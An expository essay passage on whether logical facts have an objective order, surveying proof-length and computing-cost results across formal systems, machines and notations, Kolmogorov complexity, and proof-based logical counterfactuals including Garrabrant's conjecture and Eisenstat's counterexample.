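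For the network of acquaintances, Buss and colleagues choose an expander, in which every group of up to half the people has many links to the rest, in proportion to its size. A refutation that starts with single people and ends with everyone has to pass through medium-sized groups, whose equations contain very long products. Moving half of a product to the other side of the equation halves the degree, but they prove that no method does much better. Ben-Sasson and Impagliazzo (2010), in *Random CNF's Are Hard for the Polynomial Calculus*, make the comparison almost exact. Let $w$ be the smallest possible number of variables in the longest equation of a refutation by addition over $F_2$. Over a field of any other characteristic, the degree needed is about $w/2$, provided that $w/2$ is at least the number of variables in the longest starting equation.

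A parity condition on fifty handshakes means the same thing over both fields, but it has degree 1 over one, where it is a sum, and degree about 25 over the other, where it is a product.

For these party problems, refutations of high degree must also be long, where length counts every term in every line. Buss and colleagues show that a refutation over a field of the wrong characteristic needs exponentially many terms as the party grows, while the short refutation over $F_2$ needs only polynomially many. In the mod-3 version, people make payments to each other. Each person's payments minus receipts must leave remainder 1 when divided by 3, and so must the number of people. The payments and receipts cancel overall, so the total should be 0, but the conditions make it 1 modulo 3. This version has a short refutation over $F_3$ but only exponentially long ones over $F_2$, so the order reverses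 for length as well as for degree.

The choice of field also affects what a computer finds first. The Gröbner basis algorithm, a standard method for solving polynomial equations, produces a refutation of this kind as it runs. If it writes its polynomials out term by term, it takes at least as long as writing out the refutation, so it needs exponential time over a field where every such refutation is exponentially long.

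One way to avoid choosing between the fields is to calculate with the remainders modulo 6. These don't form a field, because you can't always divide, but the rules still make sense, and a refutation may end with any non-zero constant. For the original problem about pairs, adding the equations and multiplying by 3 gives 3 = 0. For threes, adding them and multiplying by 2 gives 2 = 0. Both refutations have degree 1, so the two facts tie. But Buss and colleagues show that the corresponding fact about groups of five is hard to prove modulo 6, since 5 and 6 have no common factor. Working modulo 30 removes that difficulty, but groups of seven are still hard. For every such modulus, there is a prime group size for which the fact is hard to prove.

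The polynomial calculus is a weak system by the standards of ordinary logic, which limits what this example can establish. Pudlak notes that researchers can prove large lower bounds for natural tautologies only in very weak systems. Still, the example shows that two systems with the same theorems can differ in which theorems are much harder to prove than others.

### Proofs without lemmas

A larger gap appears when Gerhard Gentzen's sequent calculus of 1935, a system that mathematicians would recognise, loses its cut rule. The version used here is for first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some". The cut rule allows the use of lemmas. If you have proved L, and have proved T using L, you may conclude T. Gentzen showed that every theorem also has a proof without this rule.

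Every formula in such a cut-free proof is part of the theorem, apart from changes in the terms that stand for objects. A defender of a canonical order might therefore say that cut-free proofs measure how much work the theorem itself takes, without the help of clever lemmas. That would be the right kind of reason, since it does not appeal to habit.

The logicians Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov showed in 1979 that removing cuts can lengthen proofs by more than any fixed number of exponentials. Pudlak gives a simple example. Let $I$ be a property of numbers. Suppose that 0 has it and that whenever $x$ has it, so does $x + 1$. Let $E_n$ be the number reached by starting from 0 and replacing the current number by 2 raised to that power $n$ times, so that $E_1, E_2, \ldots$ are 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on. The theorem is that $E_n$ has property $I$, given the two assumptions and a few laws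 of addition and powers of 2.

Without lemmas, the only way to prove I($E_n$) is to derive I(1) from I(0), I(2) from I(1), and so on up to I($E_n$). No step can be left out. If a proof never used the step from 7 to 8, everything it did use would still be true if I(x) meant "x is at most 7", but the conclusion would be false. Pudlak concludes that a cut-free proof needs at least $E_n$ lines. For $n = 6$, that is a tower of five twos.

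A lemma avoids this. Call $x$ a good exponent if adding $2^x$ to any number with property I gives another number with property I. Then 0 is a good exponent, because $2^0 = 1$. If $x$ is a good exponent, so is $x + 1$, because adding $2^{x+1}$ is the same as adding $2^x$ twice. "Good exponent" therefore satisfies the same two assumptions as I, so we can repeat the construction to define stronger and stronger properties. After $n$ rounds, the last property holds of 0, so the one before it holds of $2^0$, the one before that holds of $2^{2^0}$, and so on until I holds of $E_n$. If the properties are written carefully, the length of the whole proof is only polynomial in $n$.

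George Boolos's *A Curious Inference* (1987) gives a more extreme example. Its premises are of the same kind, but they define a function that grows faster than any tower of exponents, and the conclusion is that one particular value of the function has the property. In second-order logic, which allows statements about all properties, the proof takes about a page. In first-order logic a proof exists, but it has more symbols than anyone could write down. The first-order proof may use lemmas here, but the most useful one can't be stated in first-order logic.

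A gap this wide reverses the order of some pair of theorems, as the speedups from stronger theories do. The tautology "A or not A" can replace the equation $t = t$ in the argument, since its shortest cut-free proof is only a few times as long as A. For a suitably long A, the theorem about $E_n$ comes before "A or not A" when lemmas are allowed and after it when they are not.

It may help the defender of an objective order somewhat that there seem to be few orders to choose from. Pudlak observes that natural systems for first-order logic fall into two classes, the unrestricted ones and the cut-free ones, and that the known differences in proof length within each class are much smaller. He finds this surprising and asks whether a theorem could explain it. But someone would still have to choose between the two classes. In the cut-free class, $E_6$ is further away than any theorem anyone has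 ever proved, although its proof with lemmas is quite short.

### Lines against symbols

The different orders described so far came from different systems. But even within one system, the order of two proofs of the same theorem can reverse depending on what we count.

Abbreviations are a familiar case. Suppose a proof gives a long formula the name $p_1$, then gives the name $p_2$ to a formula that contains $p_1$ twice, and so on up to $p_{20}$. Written out in full, the last formula contains over half a million copies of the first. If the proof uses these names only to shorten formulas and expand them again later, we can remove the lines that shorten and expand, and write every formula out in full. The new proof has fewer lines but far more symbols.

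Pudlak reports a result by Buss showing that some theorems have no proof that is shortest in both lines and symbols. For one version of the sequent calculus, no program can decide whether a given statement has a proof of at most $k$ lines. But there is a computable limit $F$, depending on the statement and on $k$, such that any statement with a proof of at most $k$ lines also has a proof of at most $F$ symbols. If the same proof could always meet both limits, a program could decide whether a $k$-line proof exists by checking every proof of up to $F$ symbols. So some theorem has a proof of at most $k$ lines, but its proofs of at most $F$ symbols all have more than $k$ lines.

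Whether a change of rules makes any difference can also depend on how we measure proof length. A Frege system has a few axiom schemes and a few simple rules, such as inferring B from A and "if A then B". We can extend it by allowing abbreviations, or by allowing any formula to be substituted for a variable in a theorem already proved. The two extensions can need very different numbers of lines to prove the same theorem, although the numbers of symbols they need are polynomially related.

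In a Frege system, proving the tautology "$p$ or not $p$" with $2^n$ negation signs in front takes a number of lines proportional to $2^n$. Abbreviations don't reduce the number of lines, but a substitution rule does, because it can double the number of negation signs repeatedly. Given "if $q$, then $q$ with $2^k$ negation signs", substituting $q$ with $2^k$ signs for $q$ gives a second implication, and chaining the two gives the statement for $2^{k+1}$ signs. A number of lines proportional to $n$ is therefore enough. The proof still has at least $2^n$ symbols, because the theorem is that long.

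The two extensions therefore order the tautologies very differently if we count lines, but nearly the same way if we count symbols. Plain Frege systems and those with abbreviations have the same proof lengths up to a polynomial if we count lines. Nobody knows whether this also holds for symbols, though Pudlak conjectures that abbreviations sometimes save more than a polynomial.

### Is there a best system?

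Agreement up to a polynomial suggests that perhaps only small differences in length depend on the formalism.

Cook and Reckhow (1979) provided the framework for studying this question in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*. They defined a proof system for a set of statements as any method of writing proofs in which all statements in the set, and only those, have proofs, and a computer can check each proof in polynomial time. One system simulates another if there is a polynomial $p$ such that every statement with a proof of $s$ symbols in the second system has a proof of at most $p(s)$ symbols in the first.

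Any two Frege systems, the ordinary textbook kind, simulate each other. If they use the same connectives, each rule of one has a fixed derivation in the other, so replacing every use of the rule with a copy of that derivation lengthens the proof only by a constant factor. If the connectives differ, the translation is harder, but the proof still grows only polynomially. By contrast, neither the polynomial calculus over $F_2$ nor the same calculus over $F_3$ simulates the other.

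In *Propositional Proof Systems, the Consistency of First Order Theories and the Complexity of Computations* (1989), Krajíček and Pudlák asked whether there is a proof system for the tautologies that simulates all the others. Proofs in such a system, called optimal, would be at most polynomially longer than those in any other system, which is an objective reason to prefer it.

There might be several optimal systems, but they would simulate each other, so they would agree on which of two facts has the shorter proof whenever the gap is large enough. Suppose a proof of $s$ symbols in either of two such systems can be translated into a proof of at most $p(s)$ symbols in the other, where $p$ is an increasing polynomial. Let $a$ be the length of A's shortest proof in the first system. If B's shortest proof there is longer than $p(p(a))$, then A also has the shorter proof in the second system. A's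 shortest proof in the second system has at most $p(a)$ symbols, and if B's were no longer than that, translating it back would give a proof of B in the first system of at most $p(p(a))$ symbols. With $p(s) = s^2$, a fact with a proof of 10 symbols in the first system precedes, in both systems, a fact that needs more than 10,000 symbols in the first.

That would still be much less than a canonical order, because the polynomial depends on which two systems we compare, and for any single pair of facts some polynomial is large enough to cover the gap. A comparison between infinite families of facts would be canonical if the proof lengths in one family grew faster than any polynomial in the proof lengths of the other. We couldn't use such a comparison to decide whether 1 + 1 = 2 comes before 2 + 2 = 4, or one agent's choice before another's, because those questions are about single facts.

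It is also an open question whether an optimal proof system for the tautologies exists (Egidy, 2026, *The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems*). The usual conjecture is that none does. Proving this would be very hard because it would also show that NP and coNP differ, and whether they do is one of the central unsolved problems of computer science. If they were equal, some system would have polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies, and any such system is optimal.

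Egidy also gives a reason why familiar methods can't settle whether the tautologies have an optimal proof system. Complexity theorists often test an argument by supposing that all computers have access to an oracle, a device that answers certain questions in one step. Many arguments work equally well with any oracle. But the tautologies have an optimal proof system with some oracles and not with others, so no argument of that kind can show which is true without an oracle.

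If PA is consistent, its theorems have no optimal proof system, although the tautologies might have one. Jochen Messner proved in 1999 that a set has no optimal proof system if it is hard for coNE, the class of problems for which a computer can verify every "no" answer in exponential time, given the right evidence. Every problem in coNE can be decided by a program that always answers yes or no. For such a program, PA proves "this program answers yes on this input" exactly when the program does so. Any problem in coNE therefore translates quickly into a question about what PA proves, so the set of PA's theorems is hard for coNE.

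Egidy (2026), in *Recursive Jump Operators and Optimal Proof Systems*, adds that for the sets covered by Messner's results, a program can take any proof system and produce another that the first can't simulate. Given any candidate for the best proof system for the theorems of PA, a program can therefore produce one that proves some theorems in far fewer symbols.

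## Is an order by computing cost more stable?

Computing cost, measured in steps, depends on what the machine can do in one step and on the notation for its input. Unlike proof length, it doesn't depend on axioms, so it may look like a better basis for an order. If a program takes fifty steps to print its answer, adding a theorem to PA as an axiom won't make it any faster.

### One tape or two

A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol. Its head reads and rewrites one square at a time and moves at most one square per step, following a finite list of instructions. Some Turing machines have several tapes, each with its own head.

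The number of tapes affects how many steps a machine needs to recognise palindromes, strings such as 0110 that read the same forwards and backwards. A two-tape machine can copy a string of $n$ symbols onto its second tape, return one head to the start, and compare the string with its copy by moving the heads in opposite directions. This takes about $3n$ steps. A one-tape machine has to carry each symbol across the tape to compare it with its partner at the other end. If it crosses out symbols as it goes, its trips have lengths $n$, $n - 1$, $n - 2$ and so on, which add up to about $n^2/2$ steps.

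A cleverer program wouldn't help much. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) cites a 1965 proof that a one-tape machine needs a number of steps at least proportional to $n^2$. According to *Constructive Separations and Their Consequences* (2022), Maass showed that this holds even for one-tape machines that may guess.

The proof uses palindromes that consist of a string $x$ of length $n$, then $n$ zeros, then the mirror image of $x$. When the head crosses a boundary between two of these zeros, it carries only the machine's internal state, and the number of possible states is fixed. What happens on each side of the boundary depends only on the symbols there and the sequence of states in which the head crosses. If two different strings $x$ and $y$ produced the same sequence at the same boundary, the machine would therefore also accept $x$ followed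 by the zeros and the mirror image of $y$, which is not a palindrome. So all $2^n$ strings need different sequences at any given boundary, and most of these sequences must have a length at least proportional to $n$. Since there are about $n$ such boundaries, the total number of steps is at least proportional to $n^2$.

For a reversal we need a second task that takes between $n$ and $n^2$ steps on both machines. One such task is to print $n\sqrt{n}$ marks, with the square root rounded down, when the input has $n$ symbols. This takes at least about $n^{1.5}$ steps, since a head prints at most one mark per step. A one-tape machine can get close to that minimum by computing the number of marks in binary and carrying a countdown along the tape as it prints, which takes about $\log n$ steps per mark.

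| Task, for an input of $n$ symbols | One tape | Two tapes |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a palindrome | about $n^2$ | about $n$ |
| Printing $n\sqrt{n}$ marks | at most about $n^{1.5} \log n$ | at least about $n^{1.5}$ |

For long inputs, printing the marks comes first on one tape and recognising palindromes comes first on two.

### What the invariance thesis protects

The disagreement between these machines is limited. Ladha and colleagues report that a computation taking $T$ steps on several tapes can be done in at most about $T^2$ steps on one tape and in about $T \log T$ on two. A random-access machine, like an ordinary computer, can go straight to any numbered memory cell. Ladha and colleagues report that simulating $T$ of its steps on several tapes takes about $T^3$ steps, while *A Formalization and Proof of the Extended Church-Turing Thesis* (Dershowitz and Falkovich, 2012) gives $T^2$.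 The difference probably comes from whether an operation on long numbers counts as a single step.

The invariance thesis, which goes back to *On Tape Versus Core* (Slot and van Emde Boas, 1984), generalises from such cases. It holds that all reasonable machines can simulate each other with at most a polynomial increase in time and a constant-factor increase in memory. *Strong Call by Value is Reasonable for Time* (Biernacka, Charatonik and Drab, 2021) shows that the time bound holds even for some ways of computing in the lambda calculus, which has no tapes or memory cells and works by substituting expressions into functions.

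If the thesis is right, a large enough gap between two problems' computing times preserves their order. Going from two tapes to one at most squares the time, so if one problem takes more than the square of another's time on two tapes, it also takes longer on one tape. Palindromes and $n^3$ marks meet this condition, but palindromes and $n\sqrt{n}$ marks don't. As with proof systems, though, a gap must exceed every polynomial to preserve the order in all cases.

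Some differences in computing time hold whichever machine is used. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* compares deciding whether two numbers have a common factor greater than 1 with deciding whether White can win from a given position in chess on an $n \times n$ board. Euclid's method solves the first problem in a number of divisions at most five times the number of decimal digits. Theorists have proved that the second needs exponential time, so no polynomial method exists. The common-factor problem therefore comes before generalised chess on every reasonable machine, which is the best example so far of an objective order.

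This order is only as objective as the choice of which machines count as reasonable. A machine that multiplies numbers of any size in one step clearly doesn't. If it starts with 2 and squares $n$ times, it reaches a number with more than $2^n$ binary digits, which a Turing machine can't even write down in polynomial time. Quantum computers are a harder case. They could factor numbers in polynomial time using Peter Shor's algorithm, but the best known way to simulate them on an ordinary machine takes exponential time. If no ordinary machine can factor numbers in polynomial time, as much of cryptography assumes, then for some large enough $k$, factoring $n$-digit numbers comes before printing $n^k$ marks in the order for quantum computers and after it in the order for ordinary machines.

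Ladha and colleagues argue that nobody can currently draw the boundary precisely, because deciding whether quantum or randomised machines fall inside it would settle famous open problems. In practice, theorists count a machine as reasonable if someone has proved that a Turing machine can simulate it with a polynomial increase in time. This makes the thesis true by definition, so it can't be a reason to prefer those machines.

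Dershowitz and Falkovich avoid this circularity for a large class of machines. They start from a general description of deterministic, step-by-step algorithms that don't interact with anything outside, and prove that a Turing machine can simulate all of them with a polynomial increase in time. Within that class, changing the machine can't reverse an order by computing cost if the gap between the costs exceeds every polynomial.

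### Changing the notation

The invariance thesis compares machines that receive the same strings. Numbers are not strings, so someone has to choose how to write them.

Adding 1,155 and 1,352 in decimal notation means working through four columns to get 2,507. Multiplying them by the school method takes sixteen products of single digits, and then some additions, to get 1,561,560. Binary notation has more columns, but multiplying still takes more steps than adding.

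Now suppose we write every number as a list of its prime factors, so that 1,155 is 3 · 5 · 7 · 11 and 1,352 is 2 · 2 · 2 · 13 · 13. To multiply them, we merge the lists into 2 · 2 · 2 · 3 · 5 · 7 · 11 · 13 · 13. Their sum is 23 · 109, and neither of these primes could be on either list, because a prime that divides the sum and one of the numbers must also divide the other, and the lists have no prime in common. So the lists rule out six primes for the sum but don't show which primes it has. The obvious way to find them is to convert both numbers to decimal, add them, and factor 2,507 by trial and error. By the obvious methods, then, the sum comes before the product in decimal notation but after it in factor lists.

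A clever method for adding lists is unlikely to restore the decimal order, because a fast way to add lists would also be a fast way to factor. Every number is a sum of powers of 2. For example, 2,507 is 2,048 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 8 + 2 + 1. The factor list of a power of 2 is a row of 2s, or an empty list for 1, so we could factor any number quickly by adding the lists for its powers of 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are numbers of around 400 decimal digits that we almost certainly couldn't factor with all the computers and methods now available.

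In binary, multiplication is only slightly harder than addition. The best known method takes about $n \log n$ steps for $n$ digits, and nobody has proved that multiplication needs more than a constant times $n$. With factor lists, addition seems to be harder than multiplication by more than any polynomial factor, so this reversal is more serious than the one between one tape and two.

Perhaps we should only compare notations that a machine can quickly translate into each other. Binary and decimal pass this test, but lists of prime factors don't, because multiplying out a list is quick while recovering it means factoring the number, and no quick method for that is known. The test sorts notations into groups but gives no reason to choose one group over another. Binary suits people who count and add, while factor lists would suit someone who only multiplied numbers and tested divisibility.

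Notation also affects how long an input is. Trial division looks for factors of $x$ by dividing it by every smaller number, which takes about $x$ divisions. If we write $x$ as a 0 with $x$ strokes, as in the proofs of 2 + 2 = 4, the number of divisions is proportional to the length of the input. If we write $x$ in binary, the number of divisions grows exponentially with the length of the input, and a 60-digit binary number is already larger than the age of the universe in seconds. Factoring therefore counts as easy in strokes and apparently as hard in binary, although trial division takes the same number of divisions in both.

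### Any single answer can be cheap

Results such as "about $n^2$ steps" describe how the amount of computation grows over infinitely many inputs. They can't order single facts, because a program can have any particular answer built in.

The adding program described earlier took two steps for 1 + 1 and three for 2 + 2. Suppose we add an instruction at the start that returns 4 if the input is 2 + 2 and otherwise lets the program continue. If this check counts as one step, 2 + 2 now takes one step and 1 + 1 takes three. The program still adds every pair of numbers correctly, but the order by computing cost is reversed, just as adding 2 + 2 = 4 as an axiom reversed the order by proof length.

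A program can hold any finite table of answers in this way, which limits what the chess example can show. Generalised chess needs exponential time as the board grows, but the usual 8 × 8 board has only finitely many positions. Some program therefore contains a table of who wins from each position and only has to look up the answer. Nobody knows the full table, but the program exists, and the proof that generalised chess is hard doesn't apply to it.

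An agent's choice in one Prisoner's Dilemma is also a single answer. If the agent cooperates, a program that only prints "cooperate" produces the same output almost at once. We could instead measure how long the agent itself takes, which gives a definite number on a given machine. But an agent could then make its choice logically later by counting to a billion before announcing it, and the delay wouldn't help it predict anyone.

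### Problems with no fastest program

The computing cost of a whole problem is normally the running time of its fastest program, but many problems have no fastest program. A Turing machine with a larger alphabet can pack several old symbols into one new symbol and do several old steps in one. With two or more tapes, this can cut any running time by any constant factor, apart from the time needed to read the input. For this reason, theorists usually ignore constant factors.

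In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that for some problems this is not enough. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) gives a version of his theorem with exponential speedup. There is a yes-or-no problem such that, whenever a program solves it in $t(x)$ steps, another program solves it in about $\log t(x)$ steps for all but finitely many inputs $x$. The same is true of the second program, and so on. The theorem also holds if we replace the logarithm with any computable function that grows without limit, however slowly. Such a problem has no fastest program, so we can't rank it by the running time of its fastest program, even if everyone agrees on the machine and the notation.

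The proof of Blum's theorem constructs a problem whose answers are chosen to make fast programs wrong. Let $h(x)$ be a tower of $x$ twos, so that $h(x - 1)$ is the logarithm of $h(x)$, and number all programs from 0. On input $x$, we run each program $i$ below $x$ for up to $h(x - i)$ steps. We take the lowest-numbered program that finishes in time and hasn't already been crossed off, make the correct answer the opposite of its output, and cross it off. If there is no such program, the answer is "no". A program that finished in time on infinitely many inputs would eventually be crossed off, and its output would be wrong on the input where that happened. So if program $i$ solves the problem, it needs more than $h(x - i)$ steps on all but finitely many inputs.

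We can always improve on program $i$ by using a table. Each program gets crossed off at most once, so the first $k$ programs affect the answer on only finitely many inputs. If we store what happens on those inputs in the table, we can ignore the first $k$ programs and run only the later ones, for at most $h(x - k)$ steps each. This takes little more than $h(x - k)$ steps in total, by the standards of such a fast-growing function. If $k$ is well above $i$, the new program is faster than program $i$ by at least a logarithm, except on finitely many inputs. The number of steps on any single input can't fall forever, so every input eventually becomes an exception as we move to faster and faster programs.

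*Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) describes these problems as artificial and reports a widespread belief that no natural problem behaves like this. It also mentions a method by Leonid Levin that applies whenever solutions are easy to check. The method runs all programs side by side, giving shorter ones a larger share of the time, and checks their outputs. It is slower than the fastest program by at most a constant factor, though that factor can be enormous.

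Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes an algorithm that extends this to every well-defined problem and reduces the factor to 5, apart from some smaller added terms. It searches for proofs that programs are correct and proofs of how fast they run, and spends most of its time running the best program found so far. It avoids Blum's theorem by ignoring programs without a proof of correctness. Whether a program has such a proof depends on the formal system, so an order by the running time of the fastest provably correct program would still depend on the axioms.

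### Description length

A program that contains a large table of answers is long, so we could penalize built-in answers by counting the program's length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. It assigns a number to each individual string, and therefore to each individual statement, which asymptotic running time can't do.

The number depends on the machine that runs the programs. Theorists use universal machines, which can imitate any other machine if the program starts with a suitable prefix. If $U$ imitates $V$ with a prefix of $c$ bits, every program for $V$ becomes a program for $U$ that is only $c$ bits longer. The same is true in the other direction with some other prefix. This gives the invariance theorem, as *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) states it: for any two universal machines there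 is a constant $c$ such that, for every string $s$,

$$|K_U(s) - K_V(s)| < c.$$

So if B's complexity on one machine is more than $2c$ bits above A's, A also comes first on the other machine. An additive constant can change the order much less than a polynomial can. Researchers often treat such constants as negligible. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), for example, states its results up to a machine-dependent constant, and *Law without law* (2017), which tries to derive physics from the probabilities of program outputs, picks an arbitrary universal machine.

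For a single pair, however, the constant can decide the order. Müller gives an example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. Let $s$ be a string of a million coin tosses. On some ordinary universal machine, $U_{nice}$, the shortest program for $s$ almost certainly has about a million bits, because $s$ has no pattern to exploit. A second machine, $U_{bad}$, has $s$ built in and prints it when given the program 0. When given a program that starts with 1, it removes the 1 and runs the rest on $U_{nice}$. $U_{bad}$ is also universal, but its shortest program for $s$ has one bit, while its shortest program for any other string has at least two. A string of a million zeros therefore comes long before $s$ on $U_{nice}$ but after it on $U_{bad}$.

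Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, so it ranks facts by how briefly one can specify them, not by how quickly one can derive them. For example, a short program can produce the first trillion digits of $\pi$, but it takes a long time to run. Levin proposed adding the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, but one can still choose $U_{bad}$.

### The search for a canonical machine

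$U_{bad}$ looks unnatural, and Müller tried to define this unnaturalness mathematically. His idea was that unnatural machines are hard for other machines to imitate. $U_{bad}$ needs only the prefix 1 to imitate $U_{nice}$, but $U_{nice}$ needs a prefix of about a million bits to imitate $U_{bad}$.

To measure this over all universal machines, he considered a random walk from machine to machine. The walk starts at any universal machine, which reads one random bit. From then on it behaves like some machine, possibly a different one, and that machine is the next stop on the walk. For instance, $U_{bad}$ turns into $U_{nice}$ after a 1. If a bit would lead to a machine that isn't universal, the walk takes the other bit. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares would measure how natural the machines are. One could then average the probability of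 each string over all machines, and the result would no longer depend on an arbitrary choice of machine.

Müller proved that the walk never settles down. He constructed an infinite series of universal machines $M_1, M_2, M_3, \ldots$ in which $M_i$ reads $i$ bits and turns into $M_{i+1}$ unless they are all zeros. The chance of leaving the series is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third, and so on. The chance of never leaving is therefore

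$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{3}{4} \cdot \tfrac{7}{8} \cdots \approx 0.29,$$

so the walk can wander off forever.

A second proof gives a deeper reason. A computable relabelling of strings can give different strings different labels and use every string as a label. If we relabel the outputs of every universal machine in this way, we get the same collection of machines, and they imitate each other exactly as before. The walk therefore can't give a string and its label different probabilities. Different relabellings can turn any string into infinitely many others, so all of these would need the same probability. Infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1 or less unless they are all zero.

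The walk does settle on some smaller collections of machines. In Müller's example, every machine resets to one fixed universal machine whenever a certain string of bits appears in its input. But someone has to choose the string and the fixed machine. Relabelling the outputs of any such collection gives another collection that works just as well but assigns the probabilities to different strings.

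Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constant must fail, because we can always rename the things that strings stand for. That goes further than his theorems, which concern this particular walk. A machine only prints strings, and which string expresses 1 + 1 = 2 depends on the notation. So even though logical statements already have meanings, a different notation could still swap the string for "1 + 1 = 2" with the string for a random equation a million digits long. Ruling out such a swap would require a reason to prefer one notation, the same problem that arose with factor lists.

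### How far can two formalisms disagree?

The size of the possible disagreement determines how large a gap must be before an order is safe from a change of formalism.

| Largest disagreement | Where it occurs | What keeps its order |
|---|---|---|
| Additive constant | Description length on two universal machines | Any two strings whose lengths differ by more than twice the constant, which can itself be of any size |
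| Polynomial | Running time on two reasonable machines; proof length in symbols in two Frege systems | Families of problems or theorems whose costs differ by more than any polynomial |
| Exponential or worse, but with a computable limit | Proof length with and without lemmas, or from the two axiomatizations of Presburger arithmetic; probably also the cost of adding numbers in binary and as factor lists | Only pairs or families whose gap exceeds that limit |
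| No computable bound | Proof length in PA and in second-order arithmetic | No gap that one could compute in advance is large enough to guarantee the order |

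## What happened when decision theorists built counterfactuals on proof length?

Decision theorists ran into these problems when they tried to define logical counterfactuals using proofs. The most direct way is to ask what a formal system can prove about each action. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that does this when the agent's choice is the output of a program and the environment is a larger program containing the agent. The procedure goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst, checking each action in turn. It recommends the first action for which PA proves "if the agent takes this action, it gets this payoff".

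In the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents, the procedure first looks for a way to get 3, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. There isn't one, because both agents always make the same move. It then looks for a way to get 2, finds a proof that cooperating achieves this, and recommends cooperation. The procedure needs no separate assumption that the other agent is a copy, since that follows from the two programs.

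No computer could run this procedure, because no program can decide for every statement whether PA proves it. Soares and Fallenstein intend it as a definition of the best action, but the definition has a flaw. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low give payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and we apply the procedure to an agent whose program always outputs Low. PA proves that this agent doesn't choose Med, so it also proves "if the agent chooses Med, it gets 3", because a conditional with a false "if" part is true. If the procedure checks Med before High, it returns Med as the best action.

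This can't mislead an agent whose own program is the procedure. If PA proved that such an agent doesn't take some action, it would also prove that the action leads to the best payoff. The search would then stop in its first round, at an action that PA proves leads to the best payoff. That couldn't be the ruled-out action, because PA would then have proved something false, so the agent would take a different action and get the best payoff. If PA doesn't rule out any of the agent's actions, there are no spurious proofs of this kind. But Soares and Fallenstein find the failure with other agents troubling, and they doubt that logical implication is the right basis for counterfactuals.

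### Garrabrant's conjecture

In May 2015, at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in Berkeley, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof length could separate genuine counterfactual consequences from spurious ones. Under his conjecture, B is a genuine counterfactual consequence of A when "if A, then B" has a much shorter proof than "if A, then not B".

The idea makes sense when A is false but hard to refute. Both "if A, then B" and "if A, then not B" are then theorems, but a proof of the spurious one usually has to refute A first, while a proof of the genuine one can go straight from A to B. One of Garrabrant's examples concerns 3SAT, a problem to which computers can quickly reduce every other problem in NP. If computers could solve 3SAT quickly, P would equal NP, and the proof is in textbooks. If P and NP in fact differ, "if computers could solve 3SAT quickly,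 P would not equal NP" is also true, but the obvious way to prove it is to prove that P and NP differ, which nobody has done.

Most people at the workshop thought the conjecture had to be wrong. When they failed to find a counterexample, they started calling it the "Trolljecture".

Garrabrant left his claim informal on purpose. He didn't define a legitimate counterfactual consequence and relied on examples that people agreed on. "Much shorter" could mean half as long until someone found a case that depended on the exact ratio. He also didn't specify a formal system for the proofs, because he wanted to rule out counterexamples in which "if A, then not B" has no proof in PA but has a very short one in a stronger system, and this short proof is the reason people think B is not a legitimate consequence.

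This is a reasonable precaution, since it would be unfair to test the conjecture in a system that lacks the relevant facts. But it means people choose the system partly based on which counterfactual they already believe.

### A proof that runs backwards

Sam Eisenstat soon found a counterexample and presents a simplified version in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. An agent chooses between two actions. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if not. Action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10", and otherwise takes action 2.

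PA proves that the agent takes action 1 if and only if PA is inconsistent. If PA is inconsistent, it proves every statement, including the one the agent is looking for, so the agent takes action 1. For the other direction, suppose the agent takes action 1.

1. The agent's search must have succeeded, so PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10".
2. PA also proves that the agent takes action 1, because it can check the proof that the search found and work out what the agent does next.
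3. From these two statements, PA proves that the agent gets 10.
4. The agent gets 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves Con(PA).
5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can prove this only if it is inconsistent. So PA is inconsistent.

All of this reasoning, including the proof of Gödel's theorem, can take place inside PA. Action 1 yields 0 if PA is inconsistent, so PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0".

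If PA is consistent, it doesn't prove "if the agent takes action 1, it doesn't get 0". Action 1 yields either 0 or 10, so this statement is equivalent to the one the agent tries to prove. If PA proved it, the agent would take action 1, but we have just seen that this happens only if PA is inconsistent. So the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0" but doesn't prove the rival conditional, which satisfies the conjecture's condition however we define "much shorter". The conjecture then implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have got 0 and PA would have been inconsistent.

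Intuitively, the agent would have got 10, because PA is consistent whatever the agent does. The example also works if the agent only looks for proofs up to some large length, which answers the objection that a statement with no proof has no proof length to compare. In that case PA can prove, by running the search to the end, that the agent takes action 2, so the rival conditional has a proof too. That proof must be longer than the agent's limit, since otherwise the agent would have found it. The proof that action 1 yields 0 is still short by comparison.

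One could also defend the conjecture's answer by saying that PA's consistency is up to the agent, from the point of view of someone who reasons in PA and can't prove that PA is consistent. A commenter who raised this idea mostly didn't believe it. If PA only lacked the information, you would expect the payoff to be left open, but it comes out as 0. Eisenstat similarly argues that even someone unsure about the payoff should be surprised by a counterfactual that assigns certainty to the less plausible answer.

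The counterexample also resembles the kind that Garrabrant wanted to exclude. PA can't prove "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10", but PA with Con(PA) proves it in a few lines, and those lines are why we believe it. Eisenstat replies that the proof in PA is suspect, because its first step reasons from the agent's action back to the search that caused it. In one of Pearl's diagrams, supposing a different action can't change the action's causes.

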